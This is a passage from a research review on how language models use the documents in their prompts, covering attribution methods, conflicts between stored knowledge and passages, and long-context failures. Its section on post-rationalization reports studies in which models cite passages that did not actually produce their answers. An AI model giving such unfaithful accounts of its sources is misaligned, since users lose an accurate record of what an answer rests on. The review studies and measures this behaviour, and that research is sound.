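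The biography could also have a clearly negative score, meaning that removing it made the wrong answer more likely. In that case, the model used the biography but gave it too little weight. A researcher can check this by also measuring how the biography changes the probability of the right answer. If it raises the probability of "Helen Pitts Douglass" from 1% to 30%, the model did not overlook it.

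Cohen-Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that models misuse passages they have found. They scored how much each sentence in the context contributed to Llama-3-8B's answers, then asked the same questions with only the highest-scoring text. The answers improved on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. If the model had relied on the wrong passages, keeping only those passages should not have helped. The researchers conclude that the model had sometimes found the right passages but misinterpreted them because of the surrounding text. However, they kept up to 16 sentences on HotpotQA, along with the documents those sentences came from, and up to 128 on Natural Questions, so the remaining text may have included needed passages that the model had barely used the first time.

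High scores can also mislead, because removing a sentence sometimes changes the meaning of its neighbours. If one sentence places John in Boston, the next places Charlie in New York, and a third says that "he" visits San Francisco, then deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. The sentence about Charlie may therefore get a high score for an answer about San Francisco, although it never mentions the city.

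### Two passages that state the same fact

A near-zero score is harder to interpret, because a model can use a passage it didn't need. Suppose that passages A and B both state that Douglass married Helen Pitts, and that the model needs only one of them to answer correctly. The log-odds of the correct answer are 3 (a probability of about 95%) with at least one passage and −3 (about 5%) with neither.

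| Passages in the context | Log-odds of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 3 |
| A only | 3 |
| B only | 3 |
| Neither | −3 |

Leave-one-out gives both passages a score of zero, because removing either changes nothing. Yet removing both cuts the answer's probability from 95% to 5%.

ContextCite does better because it sometimes removes both passages. When subsets are equally likely, a passage's weight is the average log-odds with the passage minus the average without it. With A in the context, the log-odds are always 3. Without A, they are 3 half the time and −3 the other half, for an average of 0. Passage A therefore has a weight of 3, and so does B. If only one passage had stated the fact, its weight would have been 6, so the two copies split the credit.

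Each passage's weight shrinks quickly as more passages state the same fact, because a random subset rarely omits all of them. If n passages state the fact, each one's weight is 6 / 2^(n−1) before LASSO reduces it further.

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out score of each | ContextCite weight of each | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
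| 5 | 0 | 0.375 | 1.875 |

Five copies of a decisive fact can thus look less important than one moderately useful sentence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested setting aside a few removals to check whether the linear model predicts their effects.

Repeated facts are common in practice. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines long documents with text, tables and charts. For half of the questions whose evidence also appeared on another page, a keyword search returned both pages in its top five results. When the researchers ran ContextCite with 128 removals, the copies together received about as much credit as a single passage in a comparison case, as in the two-copy example above.

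The remedy is to remove all the copies together, but someone has to find them first. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) instead uses a method called RISE, which credits a passage only for what the rest of the context cannot supply. This stops duplicates from inflating the scores and helps identify unique evidence. But a passage with an exact copy elsewhere in the context should get little or no credit, however much the model drew on it, so a low RISE score is poor evidence that the model ignored a passage.

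The same ambiguity affects wrong answers. If two passages contradict the model's answer, removing either may change nothing, because the other still provides evidence against it. Each would then score near zero under leave-one-out, even if the model had processed the evidence in both and still given the answer they contradict.

### Influence through the model's own words

A passage can also affect a statement indirectly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that reads someone's birth year, writes that he was born in 1990, and then writes that he is 34. ContextCite keeps the first statement in place when it scores the second, so removing the passage may change little, because the model can still calculate the age from the first statement.

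This matters most for models that reason step by step, since nearly everything in their final answers follows from text they have already written. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces influence through those intermediate steps. Its method, CAGE, scores how much each generated sentence depends on the prompt and on every earlier generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path back to the prompt and adds up the results.

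Suppose the statement about age draws 90% of its influence from the statement about 1990 and 10% directly from a sentence giving today's date. If the statement about 1990 draws entirely on the passage with the birth year, that passage's share of the influence is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the date's share is 0.1. A method that counts only direct influence would attribute the statement about age to the date alone. CAGE improved attribution accuracy by up to 40% on average across the models and datasets that Walker and Ewetz tested.

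The scaling makes CAGE less useful for diagnosing errors. The prompt's shares always add up to 1, so CAGE can show how influence was divided among parts of the prompt but not that the answer came mainly from stored knowledge. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes evidence that the model used a passage but gave more weight to something else.

### Context that repeats what the model knows

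A model's stored knowledge can duplicate a fact in the prompt, and editing the prompt doesn't remove that copy. For example, a model that has already learned someone's birth year might read the same year in a passage and then miscalculate the person's age. Removing the passage leaves the wrong age just as likely, so the passage scores near zero. That score makes an arithmetic error look like a failure to use the evidence.

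In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this by controlling part of what the models knew. They fine-tuned a copy of each of three open-weight models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then built contexts for 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each context combined three passages from that collection with three from a collection not used in the fine-tuning. Each original model and its fine-tuned copy received the same contexts, so differences in their attributions should mostly come from the training.

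The researchers compared ContextCite with three other methods. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with less computation, TracLLM searches long contexts for the passages the answer depended on, and TokenShapley combines estimates of each token's contribution with comparisons of the model's internal states. The table gives two measures for each method. *Agreement* is how similarly the method ranked the passages for the original and fine-tuned models. It gives most weight to the top of the ranking and equals 1 when the rankings are identical. *Quality* is how well the three highest-scoring passages accounted for the original model's gain in accuracy from the context.

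| Method | Agreement: Llama 3 8B | Agreement: Qwen3-8B | Agreement: Qwen3-32B | Quality: Llama 3 8B | Quality: Qwen3-8B | Quality: Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| TokenShapley | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| AttriBoT | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| TracLLM | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

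Quality is the square root of the product of two measurements. The first is the share of the gain that remains when the model receives only the top three passages, and the second is the share that disappears when it receives only the other passages. For Qwen3-32B, TracLLM's top three passages recovered the whole gain, but removing them lost only 44% of it. The other three passages evidently contained much of the same information, so duplication affected even this experiment on stored knowledge.

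After fine-tuning, scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards, while TokenShapley's changed only slightly. Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could show which passages came from the fine-tuning collection. They used only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without any context and the original model could not. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

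Whether the lower scores are mistakes depends on what attribution is supposed to measure. Trinh and colleagues hold that a passage still contributes its knowledge when the model has the same knowledge in its parameters, so the passage's score should not fall. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define a passage's contribution as the effect of removing it, so its score should fall when the model can answer without it. They had already noted that this might confuse users. The experiment is also limited because the models' original training data may have included some of the "new" facts.

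The usual tests of attribution would not reveal the problem, because they check how well scores predict the effect of removing text, not whether the scores identify where the knowledge came from. In the same study, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of random removals well on three standard datasets, with rank correlations between 0.77 and 0.97.

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict whether an answer came from the context or from stored knowledge. When both contained the answer, the probes attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. If those attributions were right, models often use passages they didn't need, and a removal test would not detect this. But the probes did worse when the answer's exact words appeared in an unrelated passage, so they may partly respond to matching words.

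A simple precaution is to ask the question without documents, as in Xia's no-evidence condition. If the model gives the same answer, a near-zero score does not show that it ignored the passage.

### Substituting an open model

ContextCite needs the probability of the original answer, and AT2 needs the model's attention weights. Many commercial models provide neither. A researcher might therefore run the attribution on an open model and assume that the commercial one depended on the same passages.

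In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage, and removed one sentence of the prompt at a time. They recorded how much each removal changed each model's log-odds of answering yes rather than no. They then compared models by r², the share of the variation in one model's changes that a linear formula can predict from another's, where 1 is a perfect match.

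The median r² between pairs of models was 0.718 for their answers but 0.451 for their attributions. For pairs in which an open model substituted for a closed one, the median for attributions was 0.404 and the lowest value was 0.031. Removing single words instead of sentences reduced the overall median for attributions to 0.168. Random noise explains little of the mismatch, since the highest achievable r², estimated from repeated measurements, was at least 0.913.

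Models can therefore agree on an answer while depending on different sentences. But the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 exaggerates the contrast, because answers to yes-or-no questions fall into two groups, and models that usually pick the right one will look similar. Chlenski and colleagues also split the questions by their right answer. When it was yes, the medians were 0.498 for answers and 0.428 for attributions. When it was no, they were 0.407 and 0.429.

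Average attention was a particularly poor guide. It was very similar across the open models (median r² of 0.904), but it predicted almost none of the variation in any other model's attributions (0.002). The results for AT2 are consistent with this because AT2 gives each head its own coefficient and predicts effects within the same model.

An open model can substitute for GPT-4o on some questions. The researchers ranked questions by how strongly a single sentence supported the answer given by Qwen2.5-14B, the best open substitute. In the top third, Qwen identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o's answer 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. In the other two-thirds, Qwen was right 47% of the time. Because the ranking uses only the open model, a researcher can tell in advance which attributions are more likely to hold for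 GPT-4o.

The study excludes the Claude and GPT-5 models because they don't provide probabilities. Users of such models have little evidence of what an answer depended on except the sources the model cites.

### Citing a passage that did not produce the answer

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. It is *faithful* only if the model also relied on that passage to write the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation: the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a supporting document it was given, the citation meets the first two conditions but not the third.

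In *post-rationalization*, a model writes an answer first and then cites a passage that did not produce it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls the faithfulness of citations a critical but unverified assumption, and studies how models generate citations internally.

Wallat and colleagues devised a test that needs only the model's output. They had Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset using five passages for each. They then took a phrase of two or three words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that statement, and asked the question again. Adding the phrase to an unrelated passage gives no reason to cite it, so the researchers took a citation to the altered passage as a sign that the model was matching words.

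Among cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the document with the planted phrase 12% of the time when the researchers had chosen that document at random. The rate was 57% when the model had earlier judged the document relevant but not cited it, and 55% when it had cited the document for something else. The paper's headline figure of up to 57% unfaithful citations is the rate at which one model cited deliberately altered documents in the second condition, so it doesn't show that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

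### Repeating the test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without planted words. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

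The control measures how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. For a retrieved but uncited passage, this rate is zero by design, because deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model's settings made it give the same answer to the same prompt.

The control makes a large difference for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The researchers chose these passages because they were already cited, so all of them had a citation without planting. After planting, 79–90% were cited somewhere in the new answer, which does not by itself show widespread post-rationalization. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the statement they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

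The main results come from passages that the models retrieved but did not cite. The table shows how often each model moved its citation to the altered passage. The other three models are search agents that other researchers trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers.

| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
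| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1 | 12.8% | 13.4% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| ReSearch | 14.1% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| R-Search | 14.7% | 12.2% | 18.6% | 5.9% |

The original model moved about one citation in seven on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and about one in eleven on QAMPARI. All three datasets draw on Wikipedia. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan could not determine which difference explains this. Their rates are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two studies differ in model, prompt, choice of planted words and counting method, so the gap does not show that Qwen cites more faithfully.

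Rewarding correct answers generally did not measurably improve the citations, which is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on whether the model cited the passage it had used. The only statistically significant difference was a rise of three percentage points for R-Search on RAGTruth. The experiment could probably have detected a change of about seven points, but it might have missed smaller ones.

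The comparison is limited because the researchers switched off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages, in a format the agents had not trained on. The agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources. Search-R1 also declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, so the test covered somewhat different questions for each.

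### What a moved citation proves

A moved citation does not prove that the first one was unfaithful, because the two citations come from different prompts and the model may have used different passages each time. It could have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article in the first run and from the cartoon summary, where it appears beside "plays the", in the second. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the added text does not change how the model produces its answer, and that checking this would require looking at the model's internal states.

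The second citation may not be unfaithful either. Khan and Bhuyan told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain part of the answer after they planted the words. They accept that citing it could count as following instructions, but they did not inspect a sample of cases to see how often that explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so the words' position may account for some of the effect.

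A citation that doesn't change is also weak evidence that the model relied on the cited passage. A model could write Ledger's name from memory, look for a passage that agrees, and choose the Ledger article both times because it is the best match. All its citations would then be post-rationalized, but the test would detect none of them. The rates in the table show how often a few copied words redirect a citation. They are neither a minimum nor a maximum for the rate of unfaithful citations.

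A more direct test would remove the cited passage from the original prompt and measure whether the model becomes less likely to produce the statement. A large drop in probability would show that the statement depended on the passage. If the probability didn't change, the model might have ignored the passage, or it might have used the passage but also had the same fact in its stored knowledge or in another document. This ambiguity makes the third condition for a faithful citation hard to test, and it also makes a near-zero attribution score hard to interpret.

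This uncertainty also affects sorting errors by the passages a model cites, as Xia's automatic labels did. If a model overlooks Douglass's biography, names the wrong wife from memory and then cites the biography, sorting by citation would label the error an inference failure, even though the model never used the biography.

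## When stored knowledge overrides the evidence

If a passage repeats what a model already knows, researchers can't tell from the model's answer whether it used the passage or its stored knowledge. They therefore write passages that contradict the stored knowledge, so that each source leads to a different answer. They can then count how often the model gives each one.

### Building a conflict

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, use five steps:

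1. Ask the model a question without any documents, and have it write an answer and the background facts behind it. Discard the question if the model doesn't know.
2. Replace the answer with another of the same kind, and have ChatGPT write a passage supporting the replacement.
3. Use a separate model to check that the background text and the new passage each support their own answer.
4. Give the model its own background text as a document and ask again. If its answer changes, discard the question, because the stored answer was not firm.
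5. Show the contradicting passage, alone or with others, and have the model choose between the stored answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

One passage made this way falsely gives Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cites a government website and a royal palace as proof. Another correctly names Otto Preminger as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, contradicting the model's stored answer, Martin Ransohoff.

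Xie and colleagues started with 14,267 questions from PopQA, which covers people, places and creative works. After the checks, 7,947 remained for ChatGPT but only 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. The results therefore apply to firmly stored answers, and the models were tested on somewhat different questions.

The usual measure is the *memorization ratio*:

stored answers / (stored answers + passage answers)

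The ratio is the number of stored answers divided by the number of stored and passage answers combined, so it leaves out every other response. If a model gives the stored answer to 20 questions, the passage's answer to 30 and something else to 50, the ratio is 40%, although the model kept its stored answer on only 20% of the questions.

### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer questions from passages. They selected questions that the model answered correctly, then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another name. In one edited passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany".

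The two studies seem to disagree. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports in its summary of them that models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time in the first study and followed the passage about 96% of the time in the second. The results behind the 47% varied widely. Longpre and colleagues report that models trained on Natural Questions gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, up to 75%. The 96% matches ChatGPT, which had a memorization ratio of 3.7% on PopQA when it received two contradicting passages. The ratio was 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for PaLM2.

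The type of passage explains part of the gap. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the text unchanged, so it may still point to the old answer. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the edited sentence made London the capital of the USA but still placed the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." A fluent passage written from scratch doesn't contain these clues to the old answer. Xie and colleagues tested the same models on both kinds of passage, and the models tended to keep their stored answers when names were swapped but give them up when the passage was written from scratch. This comparison is more informative than the one between the two studies because it uses the same models throughout.

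Training also explains part of the problem, because Longpre and colleagues' models had often learned the original answers during the same training that taught them to read passages. One model's memorization ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training, compared with 1.5% on those whose answers had not. When the researchers added passages with swapped names to the training data, the 27.1% ratio fell to 1.9%.

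Fluent passages also contain more argument, which matters when passages conflict. Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT one passage supporting its stored answer and one contradicting it, and it chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. When they cut the contradicting passage to a bare statement of its answer, the rate fell to 18.8%. Cutting the supporting passage the same way made almost no difference.

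### Answering before seeing the passage

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies mixed up three situations, which the paper calls *regimes*. In the first, the model sees a single contradicting passage. In the second, the passage competes with a stored answer that is already active, for example because the model has just given it. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

The study tested the first two regimes on 450 PopQA questions. Each passage was one sentence that gave a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In the "passage alone" condition, the model saw the passage and the question. In the "after answering" condition, the conversation contained the model's answer, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed, gave the passage and asked again. The table shows how often the models switched to the passage's answer. The last two columns split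 the "after answering" results by how well known the subject is, measured by monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

| Model | Passage alone | After answering | After answering, least-known third | After answering, best-known third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
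| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

(About a quarter of DeepSeek V3's responses after answering gave neither the stored answer nor the passage's.)

Most of the models nearly always followed these single sentences when the passage appeared alone, even though the sentences offered no supporting detail. So the swapped-name passages probably failed because of the clues left in them, rather than because they lacked supporting detail. But Jeripity Venkata didn't test swapped names on these models, which are also much newer.

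The drop after answering may come from having answered first or from being warned that a new source disagreed. In a third version of the test, the user wrote "You said", followed by the model's answer, in the same message as the false sentence. GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time and Claude 94.2%. Jeripity Venkata concludes that closed commercial models treat such a statement as something the user supplied, not as their own answer. The open-weight models already resisted in this version, with Llama following the false sentence 70.0% of the time and DeepSeek 80.2%. However, only the version with separate turns included the warning, which may have prompted the closed models to compare the two answers, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

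Every model except Gemini was much less likely to follow the passage when the subject was well known. In a statistical model of the "after answering" results, each 2.7-fold increase in a subject's page views lowered the odds of following the passage by 31–40%. When the passage appeared alone, page views made little difference, except for Llama, which followed it on 94.7% of the least-known subjects and 72.0% of the best-known.

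This study did not check whether the stored answers were firm. Without any passage, the models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so many of their stored answers were errors or guesses. It is sensible for a model to drop a guess when it sees a document. In the "You said" version, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong, but only 56.6% of those it had got right.

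A model may also stick to its stored answer because one of the documents supports it. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage that supported the stored answer and one that contradicted it, and GPT-4's memorization ratio rose to 65.4%. The ratio was still 50.3% with two contradicting passages and one supporting passage. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The order of the passages also mattered, though not for GPT-4. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

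### Telling the model which source to use

For the third regime, Jeripity Venkata gave the models the same false sentences for 100 of the questions and changed only the instructions. When told to use only the document, all five models followed it every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%. Gemini had almost never resisted a passage in the other tests, so its earlier results reflect a default that instructions can change.

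In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that such instructions can also fail badly. They took questions with two or more documented answers and asked each model, in several wordings, whether each answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. They then gave the model a passage and a multiple-choice question, and told it to ignore everything it had been given and answer from its own belief.

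GPT-5.2 chose its stored answer 89.2% of the time when given a passage that agreed with that answer, 33.7% when given a plausible passage that contradicted it, and 71.8% when the contradicting passage was implausible. For a question about the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party.

Mistral-7B gave its stored answer even less often when a plausible contradicting passage included an explanation of why the contradicting answer was right. The rate was 18.4% with the ordinary passage and 6.4% with the explanation added.

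GPT-5.5 could largely ignore a passage in one study, while GPT-5.2 mostly could not in the other. The studies used different kinds of passages as well as different models. Jeripity Venkata used single false sentences and warned that the document might be wrong. Sun and colleagues' plausible passages came from real sources, and the answers in them may be valid. For a question about the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, one passage describes fishing as the work of many residents, and another mentions IT, medicine and trading. A model that changes its answer after reading the second passage has disobeyed the instruction, but its new answer isn't necessarily less accurate.

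GPT-5.2 also sometimes relied on stored knowledge when told to answer only from the passage. It scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its stored answer than when the two agreed. Conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy out the sentence that answered the question.

Some of these results depend on the wording of the prompt. In the main experiment, Mistral-7B's accuracy on passage-only questions fell from 65.3% with agreeing passages to 28.5% with plausible contradicting ones. In a separate test that varied how strongly the instruction was worded, the same model did better with the contradicting passages at all three strengths.

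### Where the two answers meet inside the model

Researchers have tried to find the parts of a model that carry each answer. Attention heads can copy information from the passage to the position where the model writes its answer. Each layer also has a *feed-forward block*, which processes each token position separately. Earlier research suggests that these blocks store many of the facts a model learns in training.

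Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" They first switched off parts of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, by setting those parts' outputs to zero. Switching off early feed-forward blocks or later attention layers changed the answer's probability considerably, but switching off late feed-forward blocks changed it very little. They then stopped the final token from attending to particular words. When the model was going to answer "Paris", blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more likely, while blocking the first "France" made it less likely. The model was apparently using the country's name to recall the stored capital.

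To find the heads responsible, they ran the model once on the normal prompt and once with a placeholder in place of "Rome". They then repeated the normal run but gave one head its output from the placeholder run, holding all the other heads fixed. The head's score for carrying the passage's answer is

[P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in the normal run − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] with the head replaced

If "Rome" leads by 0.3 in the normal run and trails by 0.1 after the replacement, the score is 0.4. Jin and colleagues use the term *context heads* for heads that promote the passage's answer and *memory heads* for heads that promote the stored answer.

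Across eight models, removing context heads raised the average use of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing memory heads raised the average use of the passage from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen with the capital-city questions also shifted answers to other kinds of question, although often by less. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, removing context heads raised the use of stored answers about official languages from 18.8% to 73.7%.

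The researchers changed these heads and the answers changed, which is good causal evidence that the heads affect which answer the model gives. It doesn't show that each head has one fixed function. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tested Gemma-2B with both swapped names and fluent passages. It identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the passage's answer when names were swapped. With fluent passages, removing two of those four lowered that probability instead. For one of them, the change was +0.13 with swapped names and −0.17 with fluent passages.

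Removing more heads did not always strengthen the effect. With fluent contradicting passages, removing the single most effective head raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues think this happens because changing an early head alters the input to later ones and so changes what they do. The effect was more consistent for 6 of the model's 26 layers. Switching off the attention in any one of them favoured the stored answer with no conflict, with swapped names and with fluent passages.

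Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, studied longer answers by Llama2-7B-chat, including summaries, that contradicted accurate documents or added unsupported claims. They measured how closely the generated text matched the parts of the context that each attention head had focused on, and how much each feed-forward block changed the model's prediction of the next word. In the faulty answers, the text matched the attended context less closely for 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and the later feed-forward blocks changed the predictions more.

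Those differences are only correlations, so the researchers also intervened. They added noise to the attention of *copying heads*, which tend to reproduce text from the context, and separately amplified the later feed-forward blocks. Both changes reduced the likelihood of accurate answers more than the same changes to other heads and blocks did. This shows that accurate answers depend on those parts working normally, but not that those parts caused the original errors, because disrupting any part a task needs will hurt performance even if the errors usually have another cause.

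The repair is a more direct test. When a score based on both measurements flagged a likely error, the system strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward blocks. GPT-4o judged the resulting answers more truthful than the originals in more than half of the comparisons. But the repair changed both parts at once, so we can't tell which change mattered.

The two studies seem to disagree about late feed-forward blocks, which had little effect in GPT-2 XL but a clear one in Llama2-7B-chat. Jin and colleagues removed the blocks and looked at one-word answers, while *ReDeEP* amplified them and looked at whole responses. A block may add little to a one-word answer and still cause harm when its output becomes too strong. Settling this would require running both interventions on the same model and task.

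*ReDeEP* also reports that the model more often lost information after a head had attended to it than failed to attend to it. If so, many of these errors happened after the model had located the evidence.

### Ignored, outweighed or rightly rejected

When a model gives its stored answer instead of the one in a passage, the kind of failure depends on whether the model ignored the passage or gave it too little weight. If the passage was false, the model may have been correct to reject it.

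Researchers can check whether a model could read the passage by asking it to copy out the relevant sentence or to answer from the document alone. The models in both *Task Matters* and Jeripity Venkata's study could generally do this despite the conflict, so the passages probably weren't too hard to find or understand. But the new instruction may have directed the model to the passage, so this doesn't prove that the model used it in the run that went wrong.

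A better test keeps the original instructions and compares the probabilities of the stored answer and the passage's answer with and without the passage. If the passage makes its own answer much more likely but the stored answer is still more likely, the model did not ignore the passage. If neither probability changes, the model probably ignored it. That lack of change is easier to interpret than a near-zero attribution score for a passage that repeats stored knowledge, because when the two conflict, the model has no other strong source for the passage's answer.

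A drop in confidence is weaker evidence that the new name affected the model. When Longpre and colleagues' model kept its original answer after a name swap, its confidence fell in 62–76% of cases, depending on the questions. The new name may have made the original answer seem less likely. But the swap also removed the old name, which had supported that answer, and this could lower the model's confidence even if the new name had no effect.

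Whether a rejection was reasonable depends on the passage and on what the model knew. Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model kept its stored answer despite a fluent passage that contradicted it. They attributed 34 of these to an ambiguous passage, a question whose answer was common sense, or a question that strongly suggested its own answer. Longpre and colleagues also tested deliberately absurd edits, including one in which the United Nations guards the gates of heaven, and acknowledge that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage. Jeripity Venkata's automatically chosen answers included an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American senator Rand Paul.

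The main argument for calling a rejection of evidence an inference failure is that the model had the evidence, registered it and drew the wrong conclusion. The way models weigh evidence is also sometimes hard to defend. Reversing the order of the same two passages changed Llama2-7B's memorization ratio by almost 50 points.

The counterargument is that stored knowledge is also evidence. A model should not abandon a fact that appeared in thousands of training documents because of one unsourced sentence, and a careful reader would also need stronger evidence to give up a well-known fact than an obscure one. Llama was more likely to keep its original answer when that answer was right, which suggests that its stored knowledge sometimes protected it from false documents.

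A model can reasonably reject a passage in its prompt and still answer incorrectly. Suppose a company has replaced its chief executive since the model's training ended, and the only passage in the prompt names the new one without a date or source. A model that gives the old name may have weighed the passage sensibly, but it lacked evidence that the fact had changed, so the error is closer to a failure of evidence-gathering. If the passage gave the date of the appointment and the model still named the predecessor, the answer would be much harder to excuse as reasonable doubt.

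When the evidence doesn't show whether an answer is an inference failure, the user's request sometimes does. If a user asks what a document states, and the model reads it but reports something else, that is an inference failure, even if the model's memory is usually reliable. If the user asks what is true and the document is false, keeping the stored answer is not an error. If the user tells the model to ignore a document and it uses the document anyway, that is an inference failure even when the document is right. This happened in GPT-5.2's drop to 33.7%, where missing evidence can't explain the answers because the model had consistently endorsed the stored answer beforehand.

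## Wrong conclusions from evidence the model had

To count an error as an inference failure, a researcher has to show that the prompt contained everything needed for the correct answer, that the model could take it in, and that the answer was still wrong. Checking the prompt and the answer is usually straightforward, but showing that the model took in the evidence in the failed run is harder.

### Reciting the evidence and still failing

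Du and colleagues took problems that models can often solve, divided each into evidence and a question, and put essays by the investor Paul Graham between the two. They made the evidence as easy to find as they could by keeping it in one block near the start of the prompt, and they put the question at the end. They asked the models to solve the problems in one set of runs and to copy out the evidence and the question in a separate set. They counted any departure from the original text as a copying failure.

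The table shows the results for two open-weight models, first without the essays and then with 30,000 tokens of them.

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, solved | Llama-3.1-8B, recited | Mistral-7B, solved | Mistral-7B, recited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed variables | 96.0% → 11.0% | 100% → 83.0% | 68.0% → 2.0% | 100% → 99.0% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 87.8% → 75.5% | 99.1% → 89.0% | 70.6% → 36.4% | 95.3% → 84.6% |
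| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 63.2% → 39.0% | 97.0% → 97.0% | 54.1% → 33.8% | 97.4% → 68.5% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 57.3% → 9.7% | 100% → 89.2% | 34.8% → 0.0% | 81.5% → 91.0% |

Llama's MMLU result is the clearest. Llama recited 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, with or without the essays, but its accuracy was 24.2 percentage points lower with them. At least 242 problems therefore went from right to wrong. Only 30 recitations failed when the essays were included, so Llama must have recited at least 212 of those problems exactly.

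The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 tokens of blanks, Llama's accuracy still fell by 20.2 points on MMLU and 48 points on adding variables. When the blanks came before the evidence, leaving it right next to the question, accuracy fell by 19.4 and 20 points, respectively. The researchers then *masked* the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, whose positions stayed as far apart as if the filler were still between them. Llama's accuracy fell by 21.1 points on MMLU and 50 points on adding variables.

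The masked runs rule out distraction and leave the distance between the evidence and the question as the likely cause. Du and colleagues suggest that training biases models towards some positions over others. But distance can't explain every loss, because accuracy also fell when the evidence was right next to the question.

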